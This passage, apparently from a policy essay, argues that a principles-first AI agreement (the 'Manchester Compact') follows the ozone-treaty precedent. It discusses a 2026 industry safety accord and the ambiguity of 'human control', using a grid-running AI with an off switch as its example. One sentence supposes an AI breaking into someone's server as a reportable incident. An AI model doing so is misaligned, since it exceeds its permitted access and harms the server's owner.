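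The ozone treaties are a good precedent for this order. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer without listing any chemicals to give up. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol named the chemicals and set dates for cutting them. If governments had waited for the list before agreeing to anything, they would have had less practice at working together when the evidence arrived. Several of the compact's subjects don't depend on the word "superhuman". For example, a company can report that its AI broke into someone's server without anyone deciding how intelligent the AI is.

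Agreeing on principles can also lead companies towards measurements. In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new name for all AI. The companies agreed to develop safety standards, and Altman has since argued that discussing perplexity limits would help them do so.

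The weakness is that nobody can clearly break a principle until someone defines it. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because a tonne of a named chemical is the same everywhere, whereas governments can interpret "human control" differently. One might think it means that a person approves every important decision, and another that officials can switch the system off. Both could sign the Manchester Compact in good faith, in what Chalmers would call a verbal agreement. An AI with an off switch that ran a country's electricity grid, making thousands of decisions a minute, would comply with the compact in the second government's view and violate it in the first's. They might discover the disagreement only after the second government had come to depend on the system, which would give it a strong reason to insist on its own reading.
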